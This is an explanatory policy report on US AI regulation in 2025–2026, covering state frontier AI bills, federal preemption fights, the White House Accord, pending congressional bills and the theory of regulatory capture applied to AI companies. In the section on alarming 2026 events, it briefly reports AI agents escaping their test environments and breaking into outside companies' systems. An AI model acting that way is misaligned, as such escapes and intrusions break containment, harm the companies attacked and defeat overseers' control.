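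In Utah, the White House helped stop a frontier AI bill sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. HB 286 would have required public safety plans from the largest developers, plans to protect children who use popular chatbots, and incident reports within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On February 12, the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the senate. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a June primary, by 69.5% to 30.5%. Sponsoring the bill didn't end his career, though the margin doesn't show that voters rewarded him for it.

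### The fight over preemption

Federal officials have tried repeatedly since 2025 to override state AI laws, but Congress has not yet passed a statute that does so.

| Date | Attempt | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May–July 2025 | A 10-year moratorium on state AI laws, in a budget bill | The Senate removed it |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive Order 14365 against "onerous" state laws | In force, but it cannot cancel a state law |
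| March 20, 2026 | A White House framework for a national standard | A recommendation to Congress |
| June 2026 | A three-year freeze, in the draft Great American AI Act | The sponsors moved to a narrower bill |
| July 1, 2026 | A Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement that federal law already overrides some state laws | Still a proposal |
| July 23, 2026 | Limits on three kinds of state rule, in the first FRONTIER Act | One lead sponsor now wants a floor |
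| September 2026 | A Senate draft with preemption and new safety rules | Congress has not passed it |

The 2025 moratorium came close to passing. The House approved it as part of the budget bill. The Senate can pass a budget bill by simple majority only if its provisions mainly concern the budget. To meet that rule, senators tied the moratorium to federal broadband money, as Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* explains. States that wanted the money would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

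That vote overstates the opposition to preemption. After a last-minute compromise collapsed and the moratorium was bound to fail, even its main champion, Republican senator Ted Cruz, voted to remove it.

President Trump's December executive order then created a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court, and it cut off some broadband funds to states with laws the administration considers onerous. A president can't repeal a state law, as EPIC's director, Alan Butler, pointed out, but a lawsuit or the loss of federal money can still make a state reconsider. Colorado changed its law while the Justice Department was suing, although its legislators had been trying to revise it since well before the lawsuit.

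In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states, including Fiefia, signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They worried that companies would use it in court to strike down state laws, including ones its drafters hadn't meant to touch. The law firm DLA Piper's *US Federal* found that the draft could override three state laws on frontier developers but would leave laws on companion chatbots alone. In *Congress Should Do Something*, the lawyer Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework on frontier AI so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because of its preemption.

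The FRONTIER Act, the narrower bill that followed, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on frontier developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. FAI's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, which supports the bill, explains that states would generally have kept their power over how people and companies use AI. But SB 53, the RAISE Act and Utah's bill mostly cover those three areas, so the bill would still have stopped other states from passing similar laws.

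In September, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws. The public would get stronger rules in the short term, but states could not respond if Congress later weakened those rules or an administration didn't enforce them.

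The industry's main argument for preemption is cost. In November 2025, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption. A more modest argument, which doesn't depend on this estimate, is that a small company may struggle to follow many sets of rules.

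By December 2026, the states had the stronger position because their laws remained in force unless the states themselves had changed them. On November 19, Representative Lori Trahan, the Democrat who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, proposed replacing its preemption of state laws with a federal minimum that more protective state laws could exceed. Some state laws would be hard to compare with the federal one. If a state required faster incident reports but exempted more companies, for example, a court would have to decide whether its law was more protective.

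### The Accord and the FTC

On September 29, 2026, AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence." According to Maxwell, Trump called the agreement "morally binding," which suggests that nobody can enforce it in court.

On December 3, the White House set deadlines for six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX), which Reuters reported had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors will start work before the standards are settled. The companies choose and presumably pay their auditors, who may hesitate to criticize a client.

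The Accord could still achieve something the state laws don't, since neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires an audit. But two weeks before the signing, ARI and its allies in the coalition that wrote to the Senate had argued that voluntary commitments go only as far as companies allow. They wanted mandatory, independent audits.

The FTC has more power to compel companies. In October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer, CBS News reported. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month, Axios reported that the commission was also demanding testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. The FTC is using its existing authority over unfair and deceptive business practices, so it can act without a new law. It can pursue a company that misled customers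 about its safeguards, but it would be harder to use the same law against a company that was honest about taking a large risk.

In July, the FTC proposed that federal law overrides parts of state AI laws such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law.

### The bills before Congress

Many members of Congress have proposed AI bills, but party leaders decide which ones get a vote. In September, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing those leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. John Kennedy, another Republican, was about to introduce a bill for an AI "kill switch," and Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence. Stanciuc (2026) found no timetable for a vote on any of these bills in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI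 kill switch bill on Wednesday*.

By early December, three other bills had become the main proposals. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (D) | Adam Schiff (D) | Sara Jacobs (D), Don Beyer (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Who tests models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
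| Binding federal safety standards | No | Yes, through licensing | Yes |
| Approval before every release | No | Yes | No, but the government could block a release |
| Power to block dangerous models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The most ambitious bill, the SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain amount of human oversight. In effect, the government could forbid a company from fully automating its AI research. But most of the bill's provisions would take effect only after 18 months, so even if it became law in January 2027, companies would not have to follow them until July 2028. The Commerce secretary's emergency power to halt a model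 would take effect almost immediately.

The FRONTIER Act lost its Republican support, at least for now, when it was revised to let states set stricter rules than the federal ones. Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats behind the original. Obernolte, the lead Republican, was still talking to Trahan in December but had not formally joined the new version. Preempting stricter state rules had been part of what Republicans got from the bill, so Democrats may have to offer them something else.

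The current Congress ends in early January, so the sponsors must introduce their bills in the next one. Democrats will control both chambers, but most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to reach a final vote, and Trump could veto what passes. A frontier AI law therefore needs either Trump's agreement or many Republican votes. Trump may be less opposed to parts of the MONITOR Act than one would expect from party labels, since Hashim and colleagues describe its licensing system as a formal version of the administration's current approach.

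### Whether public opinion caused these outcomes

Public opinion can't by itself explain why AI policy changed when it did. In Pew's surveys, concern about AI jumped in 2023 and has hardly changed since. Over that period, Newsom vetoed one frontier AI bill and signed another, and the main proposals in Congress went from stopping state regulation to licensing AI models. Public concern could still have made officials ready to act once something else happened.

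The table gives a rough judgment for each outcome. Most of the polls are national, so they are weaker evidence of what voters in one state wanted.

| Outcome | Evidence that opinion mattered | Other likely causes | Likely role of opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 succeeds where SB 1047 failed | Most people wanted more regulation in both years | The sponsor dropped liability, audits and the shutdown requirement | Small |
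| The Senate removes the moratorium | Most people wanted more rules, not fewer | Governors and attorneys general defended their powers | Moderate at most |
| States regulate children's chatbots | Both parties share the fear | Deaths of teenagers, lawsuits, bereaved parents | Large |
| Newsom signs the No Robo Bosses Act after a veto | More people expected AI to reduce jobs | Unions, changes to the bill | Moderate |
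| Utah's frontier AI bill fails | None, since Republicans also want more regulation | The White House letter | Small |
| Companies sign the Accord | The signing came five weeks before the midterms | AI incidents, worried officials | Unclear |
| The FTC investigates | Distrust of AI companies | AI incidents | Small |
| Federal bills become stronger | Sponsors mention public concern | AI incidents, expert warnings, the change of control in Congress | Mostly indirect |

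The strongest rival explanation for the federal changes is a series of alarming events in 2026. Bullock dates a "remarkable shift" in the debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Before then, Trump administration officials had mostly dismissed national security risks from AI and tried to preempt state safety laws. Over the summer, AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into outside companies' systems. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked the government to help develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. Rep. Whitesides's office presented the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to their statement.

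Sponsors usually mention AI incidents and expert warnings before public opinion. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer cites "recent AI incidents" and experts' warnings. Jacobs begins with models that hacked other companies and then says Americans are rightly concerned. Schiff gave similar reasons in September in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), mainly citing warnings from experts and the industry, rogue AI agents, and Congress's earlier failure to regulate social media.

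These statements probably understate the role of public opinion, because politicians look more principled citing a danger than citing a poll. They acknowledge public opinion more openly when they write about elections. In a December series on the 2028 election, Trahan argued that Democrats shouldn't make voters wait for the guardrails they want, and Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran argued that his party should answer voters' worries about AI if it wants to win. Sanders said in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) that AI had become a major issue in the midterms and that senators were beginning to wake up.

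The midterms may have changed AI policy even though few people voted on AI. Trahan published the change to floor preemption 16 days after Democrats won the House, when the party had less need to compromise with Republicans. If voters chose Democrats mainly because of prices and the Iran war, they also strengthened the supporters of AI regulation. That would be a real effect on policy, but not evidence that hostility to AI caused it. Different economic conditions could have had the opposite effect.

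Votes haven't split simply along party lines either. Republican governors helped defeat a moratorium that the White House supported, and the White House also opposed Fiefia in Utah. State officials' wish to keep their own powers explains the resistance to preemption better than public opinion does, since a voter who wants more regulation may have no view on which level of government should regulate.

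Public opinion probably limits what officials can do. No leading bill in December would simply have stopped the states from regulating frontier AI, as the 2025 moratorium would have. But the public has had much less effect on the details of each law. Sponsors of popular bills still gave up audits, fines and bans on risky releases, which fits Culpepper's argument that business does better on details that voters don't notice.

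### Why laws to protect children pass more easily

Many more states have passed chatbot laws for children than laws on frontier AI, but the difference may only reflect how many of each legislators propose. In a hypothetical example, if legislators passed 20 of 100 children's bills and 3 of 10 frontier bills, the frontier bills would have the higher success rate, at 30% against 20%. By CCIA's count, states enacted 131 of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025, or about 12%, but that total doesn't separate children's chatbot bills from frontier bills.

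Votes in Congress show nearly unanimous support across parties for action against AI-enabled sexual exploitation. In 2025, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House vote was 409 to 2. In January 2026, the Senate unanimously passed the DEFIANCE Act, on AI-enabled sexual exploitation, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had generated sexual images of women and children on a large scale. Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes the scandal as the catalyst. No frontier AI bill has had nearly as much support in Congress.

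Such measures are easier to pass because people in both parties already worry about children's safety and the harm has identifiable victims. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son died by suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, campaigned for SB 243 alongside its sponsor. Few politicians want to tell a grieving parent that the danger is speculative. A frontier AI law mostly protects people from disasters that haven't happened, so its opponents can make that argument more easily, and its supporters have no one like Garcia to campaign with them.

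Laws protecting children also usually cost companies less. Adding a reminder to take a break is cheap compared with delaying a new model's release. The White House has fought these laws less, too. The December 2025 order said its proposed federal law should leave state protections for children in place, and both the Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act preserved many of them. The White House still opposed Utah's HB 286, which included a plan to protect children, probably because of the bill's rules for frontier developers.

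Stricter bills to protect children have had more trouble becoming law. In October 2025, the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have kept children away from companion chatbots unless companies could show that the chatbots wouldn't cause certain harms. He was concerned that it could amount to a total ban for minors. In Congress, two senators from different parties proposed a broader law on chatbots and children in June 2026, according to Sen. John Curtis's office (*Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*), but bills to protect minors were still waiting in committee in December. A bill's chances may therefore depend as much on its cost to companies as on its subject.

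Congress didn't pass Jon Husted's Ratepayer Protection Act, even though higher electricity bills are among the most common objections to data centers. People who want relief have a better chance in their own state, where a utility commission can act without waiting for Congress.

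## Regulatory capture

The sponsors of frontier AI laws dropped outside audits, large fines and a ban on risky releases to get the laws passed. Some critics would call this regulatory capture, which happens when an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. Opponents of AI safety laws also accuse companies that support the laws of regulatory capture, saying they want to burden smaller rivals. Either accusation could be right about a particular law, but a company's approval of a policy doesn't prove regulatory capture.

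### Stigler's theory

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain their own regulation, and that it works mainly for their benefit. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never used the phrase "regulatory capture," although people now associate the article with that idea.

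The state can make people pay for things or forbid them from doing things. Stigler argued that an industry can use this power to get subsidies, keep out new competitors, fix prices, or influence the sale of related products. Butter producers, for example, would like the state to suppress margarine and encourage bread. Stigler thought that an industry would often prefer limits on new competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts new companies that take a share of it. The federal board that regulated airlines had not allowed any new major carriers since 1938.

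The article's main test concerned state weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s. Trucks competed with railroads mostly on short trips, so railroads had more reason to want strict limits in states where their own trips were short. In some places the railroads' influence was obvious. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railroad stations, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one and so didn't compete with the railroad. Stigler then compared the 48 states and estimated that

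$$W = 12.28 + 0.0336\,F + 0.0287\,H + 0.2641\,Q$$

Here *W* is the weight limit for a four-wheel truck in thousands of pounds, *F* is the number of farm trucks per 1,000 agricultural workers, *H* is the average railroad trip for freight in miles, and *Q* is the percentage of highways with a high-quality surface. If two states differed only in their average railroad trip, the one with trips 100 miles longer would allow trucks about 2,900 pounds heavier. This fits the theory, but farmers' need for trucks and the state of the roads also mattered, so the railroads didn't get everything they wanted. Together, the three factors explained about half of the variation in weight limits.

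A ProMarket essay written 50 years later praises Stigler's article but says that its most famous claim, about industries acquiring regulation, goes too far. Stigler also inferred the purpose of a regulation from its effects. This is a problem because almost any regulation helps some companies more than others, so a researcher who looks for winners will nearly always find them.

### A stricter test

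Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, define capture as the repeated steering of regulation, in its text or its application, from the public interest toward the industry's interest by the industry's own deliberate action. To show it, a researcher needs three things:

- A defeasible account of the public interest, meaning one that evidence or argument could prove wrong. "Whatever the industry opposes is good for the public" doesn't qualify.
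- A shift in policy away from that interest and toward the industry's.
- Deliberate action by the industry that was effective enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the shift.

A motive isn't enough to prove regulatory capture. If a son quarreled with his father days before the father was murdered, the police would have reason to investigate the son but not enough evidence to convict him. Carpenter and Moss accept that their standard will miss some real cases of capture, because companies rarely publish their intentions. Evidence that falls short of the standard therefore doesn't prove that a company is innocent.

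They also distinguish between degrees of capture. Suppose a rule would bring the public a net benefit of *V* without the industry's influence, and *V_c* with it. Then

$$\text{weak capture: } 0 < V_c < V \qquad\qquad \text{strong capture: } V_c < 0$$

A weakly captured rule is worse than it should be but still better than no rule, while a strongly captured rule does more harm than good, so the government should repeal or replace it. Carpenter and Moss expect weak capture to be fairly common, and in the book's conclusion they call capture "neither absolute nor uni-dimensional."

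Stigler focused mainly on regulation that keeps competitors out. Carpenter and Moss think the more common problem in recent decades has been corrosive capture, in which companies weaken rules or their enforcement. One possible tool is federal preemption of state law, which federal banking agencies used in the 1990s and early 2000s to stop states from applying their mortgage laws to national banks. In the debate over AI, critics of weak laws allege corrosive capture, and critics of strict laws allege that large companies want to keep competitors out.

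### Telling capture from lobbying and honest agreement

Lobbying alone doesn't show that companies have captured a regulator, and neither does bad policy, which officials can make without companies' help. The table applies the test to a hypothetical rule requiring outside audits of AI models.

| What happens | Is it capture? |
|---|---|
| A company lobbies against the rule, but legislators keep it | No, because policy didn't change |
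| A company shows that the rule would cover harmless software by mistake, and legislators correct it | No, because the change is good for the public |
| Legislators drop a useful rule because they wrongly believe audits don't work | No, because the industry didn't cause the mistake |
| Legislators who already opposed the rule hear the same view from a company, then drop it | Not shown, because they might have dropped it anyway |
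| A company campaigns against a useful rule, and legislators drop it because of the campaign | Yes, if this happens repeatedly |

Capture is hardest to distinguish from honest agreement. A senator may sincerely believe that strict rules would help China, and AI companies may support the senator for that reason. The companies then gain influence without changing anyone's mind. An article in Democracy Journal (2015) discusses the opposite danger, that accusations of capture can be disguised accusations of bad faith and distract people from whether a policy is good.

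### Two studies of AI companies' influence

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is an early study of regulatory capture in US AI policy. They held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, six with people at US think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, and four with policy experts in Europe and Britain. They didn't contact anyone then working for a company that develops general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a list of ways to influence policy and asked which mattered most.

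| Way of influencing policy | What it means | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Deciding which problems and solutions officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers who then influence officials | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting what officials learn | 9 |
| Status | Using the prestige of technical experts and executives | 7 |
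| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, invitations to speak | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying official work | 1 |
| Information overload | Sending officials more than they can read | 1 |

Most interviewees did not think the industry had captured US AI policy, though many were concerned about its influence. Most feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none. Only three talked about companies using rules against competitors. Together, the interviewees named 14 goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it is to agree on what is in the public interest.

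The counts show which methods experts considered important, not how often companies used them or whether they worked. The study also predates the main US frontier AI laws and the super PACs of the 2026 elections. Donations would probably rank higher if the study were repeated now.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses news reports instead. It lists 27 mechanisms of capture and counts 249 instances of them in 100 articles. Birhane and colleagues say this count doesn't measure how much capture occurs, and the details support their caution. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles taken from a collection shared among researchers, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found by a systematic search. Two people labeled each article separately, and they initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. Some mechanisms are also too broad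 for Carpenter and Moss's test, such as ignoring privacy law, which a company can do without changing any regulation.

### Lobbying

Lobbyists meet legislators and officials, explain how a bill would affect their clients and often suggest different wording. This is legal, and it can be useful because legislators need to know what a bill would do. The risk is that officials hear far more from companies than from anyone else. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that industry hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023.

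Lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Other totals cover companies' lobbying on all subjects. Raw Story (2026) reported that eight technology companies spent a record $71 million in 2025, while Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) put the total for 11 companies at more than $105 million. Sludge also cited a finding by the consumer group Public Citizen that one in four federal lobbyists worked on AI that year.

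The next table gives quarterly lobbying spending from federal disclosures, in millions of dollars. Most of the figures come from Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026), *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Nvidia's figure for the spring is from The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026), and Meta's for the summer is from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Anthropic's figure for late 2025 is from the Washington Examiner's *AI giant’s lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* (2026).

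| Company | Oct.–Dec. 2025 | Jan.–Mar. 2026 | Apr.–June 2026 | July–Sept. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 6.5 | 7.1 | 5.99 | 5.9 |
| Google | 3.4 | – | 3.57 | – |
| Microsoft | 2.4 | – | 2.69 | – |
| Anthropic | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.97 | – |
| Nvidia | 1.4 | – | 1.25 | – |
| OpenAI | 0.89 | 1.0 | 1.2 | – |

Meta still spends more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI combined, but spending by those two companies is growing faster. Anthropic spent only $210,000 in 2023. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. The watchdog group's totals for earlier quarters are higher than those in the press, so the table omits its figure. Issue One (2026), a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted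 324 lobbyists paid by six technology companies in the second quarter, about three for every five members of Congress.

These sums are small next to election spending. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

The lobbying figures measure companies' effort but don't establish whether it succeeds. The main AI bills in Congress became stricter while lobbying grew. Companies may have hired more lobbyists in response to political pressure, because they expected stricter rules. To show that lobbying worked, researchers would need to trace specific changes in a bill to requests from particular companies.

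### Hiring between government and companies

Officials who hope to work for a company later may avoid angering it. Those who join a company bring contacts and detailed knowledge of how government decisions get made. One expert told Wei and colleagues that whoever writes the first AI rules will be "highly sought after" by industry. People also move from industry into government, and companies or other outside funders sometimes pay for technical staff in government offices.

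Many people have moved between government and the AI industry. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to and shareholder in the French AI company Mistral, then lobbied for an exemption in the European Union's AI Act that would have helped the company. Birhane and colleagues found 10 prominent cases in the articles they examined, with six in the United States, three in Britain and one in France. The Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group, lists more than 100 former senior officials from the Biden administration who have joined the AI industry. OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found that 53% of lobbyists for a sector that includes Microsoft and Oracle had worked in government. That sector also covers electrical equipment, so the percentage isn't specific to AI.

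None of these counts shows that officials did companies any favors. The list of Biden officials covers only moves from government into industry under one administration, and it doesn't give the share of all senior officials who made that move. A better study would compare decisions by officials who later joined AI companies with decisions by similar officials who didn't.

### Expertise and research funding

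AI companies know more about their models than any government does. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) names this imbalance as one reason AI is prone to capture, along with rapid innovation and the concentration of resources in a few companies. Officials who know they lack expertise ask the people who have it, most of whom work for the industry. Lobbyists who present a meeting as education therefore have an advantage over public-interest groups, as academics told the Associated Press.

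Companies can also choose what to reveal. Experts told Wei and colleagues that OpenAI had disclosed less about GPT-4 than about its earlier models, and that companies kept what was in their training data secret. A former congressional staffer recalled a hearing at which former government officials, who by then worked for a cryptocurrency company, mixed useful information with points that helped their employer. Legislators can't easily guard against this, because they would be less informed if they rejected all such information.

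Research funding works more slowly. A company can influence research without dictating its conclusions by paying for some questions and not others, giving favored projects access to expensive computers, or supporting academics who already agree with it. Ten of the 17 interviews included concerns about this. Birhane and colleagues note that large technology companies sponsor leading conferences on the harms of algorithms. But two of the conferences they name published the studies by Wei and Birhane, so sponsorship hasn't kept critical research out. It could still have discouraged researchers from proposing some work, which would be much harder to detect.

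### Agenda-setting and voluntary standards

A company sets the agenda when it influences what officials think the problem is. A long safety review looks like an obstacle if Congress is asking how the United States can beat China, but it looks useful if Congress is asking how to prevent a disaster. Companies can also move a debate into technical details, where they know more than their critics. Wei and colleagues' interviewees mentioned agenda-setting more than any other method, but it is one of the hardest to prove because officials can worry about China without being lobbied. Birhane and colleagues found the argument that regulation stifles innovation in 16 of their 100 articles and complaints about red tape in 15, but these counts only show how common the arguments are, not whether companies persuaded officials.

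A company's voluntary safety policy can also shape regulation when other companies copy it and legislators then treat it as the starting point for a law. In 2023, Anthropic published a policy on when it would add safeguards to more capable models, and several companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. One interviewee said that announcements like these in effect set the agenda for regulation. Another suggested that a large company may want a law that requires what it already does, because the law would cost it little and force competitors to catch up.

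SB 53 fits this pattern, since several of the largest developers had already published safety plans. But writing an industry's practice into law isn't necessarily capture, because the law stops companies from dropping the practice when it becomes inconvenient. That is an improvement if the practice was good. Whether it is capture depends on whether legislators would have asked for more without the industry's example.

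### Whether the White House Accord is capture

The public interest arguably requires independent tests of the most capable models, with results that the government can act on. This view would need to be revised if someone showed that the tests miss most dangers or cost more than they are worth. The Accord does not meet this standard, because the companies' commitments are voluntary and each company hires its own auditor.

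Although the Accord falls short, it may have moved policy slightly toward the public interest, because no federal law before September 2026 required these companies to hire outside auditors. To show that it moved policy away from the public interest, a critic would have to show that Congress or the White House would otherwise have adopted something stronger. Members of Congress have proposed the stricter MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts since the companies signed the Accord, so it hasn't ended efforts to pass stronger rules.

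The companies' intentions are also uncertain. They signed the Accord and may prefer promises to laws, but that doesn't show they made the promises to prevent a law. On this evidence, the Accord doesn't meet the test.

The Accord could still help the industry later. In 1892, the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railroad regulator, because the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal." AI companies might find the Accord useful for the same reason. Carpenter and Moss warn against reading too much into Olney's letter, which shows what one lawyer expected, not how the commission behaved. Better evidence that the Accord works this way would be company documents describing it as a way to stop legislation, or legislators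 dropping a bill because they think the Accord has solved the problem.

### Whether the European Union's delay is capture

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. Its rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. The European Parliament and the member governments then accepted a delay.

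The shift away from the public interest is easier to show here. If we define that interest as what elected representatives decided in 2024, people lost protections they would otherwise have had in 2026. In July 2025, the heads of dozens of European companies openly asked for a two-year pause of the EU's AI Act. Birhane and colleagues say the Commission "uncritically adopted" the industry's call to simplify the law.

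The cause of the delay is less clear. The Commission mainly blamed unfinished technical standards, which left companies unable to tell exactly how to comply. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister who had advised the Commission on Europe's economy, also wanted to pause the high-risk rules. If the standards were necessary, a delay could serve the public by preventing confused enforcement. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that some companies might be deliberately slowing the bodies that write AI standards. If so, the industry would have helped cause the problem that justified the delay, but one person's suspicion in early 2024 doesn't establish this.

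Another expert in the study cited a campaign group's count that 77% of senior Commission officials' registered meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. This shows unequal access during the drafting of the law, two years before the Commission proposed the delay. Elected bodies also approved the delay, and Carpenter and Moss think deregulation with such approval is less likely to be capture than deregulation by an agency acting alone. The delay comes closer to capture than the Accord does. If it is capture, it is probably weak and corrosive, since the law remains in place and the delay mainly postpones its protections.

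### Whether safety rules protect large companies

Opponents of AI safety laws often use Stigler's original theory. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that the government should license powerful AI models, and critics saw this as an attempt to keep competitors out. In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulation.

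Examples from other industries support the argument. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) reports the economist Sam Peltzman's observation that even useful safety rules can favor large companies. Proving that a drug is safe and effective costs so much that small companies struggle to do it, and the banking reforms of 2010 led many small banks to close.

Part of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it takes up a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. If a rule cost every company $5 million a year, a company with annual revenue of $20 million would spend 25% of it on compliance, while one with $20 billion would spend 0.025%.

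Supporters of the laws reply that small developers are exempt. Most of SB 53's duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. With a threshold *T*, the largest possible burden is

$$\frac{K}{S} < \frac{K}{T} = \frac{\$5\text{ million}}{\$500\text{ million}} = 1\%$$

This is a good answer to the claim that such laws would crush startups. One of Wei and colleagues' experts similarly argued that the billion-dollar cost of training a model keeps small companies out far more than paperwork does.

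The exemption is less helpful for open models, which anyone can download and modify, because large companies release some of them and would still have to follow the rules. Developers can't monitor or withdraw copies that other people run, so liability for misuse or a duty to shut a model down could be a much greater problem for open models than for closed ones. A law's fairness to open models depends on details such as whether its shutdown duty covers copies outside the developer's control. Even a duty that covered them would be capture only if a competitor had pushed for it and it did more harm than good.

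Lobbying can also produce exemptions. Experts in the study by Wei and colleagues described efforts to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the amount of computing power at which stricter rules apply. This fits Stigler's account of regulation. Under the US oil import quotas of 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8%. Small companies can be politically powerful when there are many of them, and a large company can present its own request as a defense of startups.

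*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a central AI regulator would attract many groups besides AI companies. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could all ask the regulator to protect them from AI. But the paper concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. California's SB 1047 is also evidence against the accusation that large AI companies want strict safety rules to protect them from competition. If they did, we would expect more of them to have supported the bill, but OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it.

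### What the split among AI companies changes

Both accusations are harder to prove because AI companies disagree about regulation. Anthropic's lobbyists worked on AI safety standards in 2026, and the company helped fund Public First's campaign for stronger safeguards. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety nonprofit, was therefore inaccurate when he told Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation." Adding Anthropic's lobbying spending to that of Nvidia and OpenAI gives a total for the three companies but doesn't show which policies each one wants.

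Disagreement among AI companies can protect the public, because each company has a reason to expose weaknesses in its rivals' arguments. If one company says it can't report incidents within three days, a legislator can ask another that already does. Disagreement also means that almost any law will please some company, so finding one that benefits is very weak evidence of regulatory capture.

Anthropic would have to follow the safety rules it supports, which is a reason to take its stated concerns seriously. But it could also benefit if its rivals had to spend more than it does to comply, so its support could reflect concern about safety, a search for advantage, or both. Its motives matter less than whether a rule is good for the public, because a useful rule isn't capture even if the company that asked for it makes money from it.

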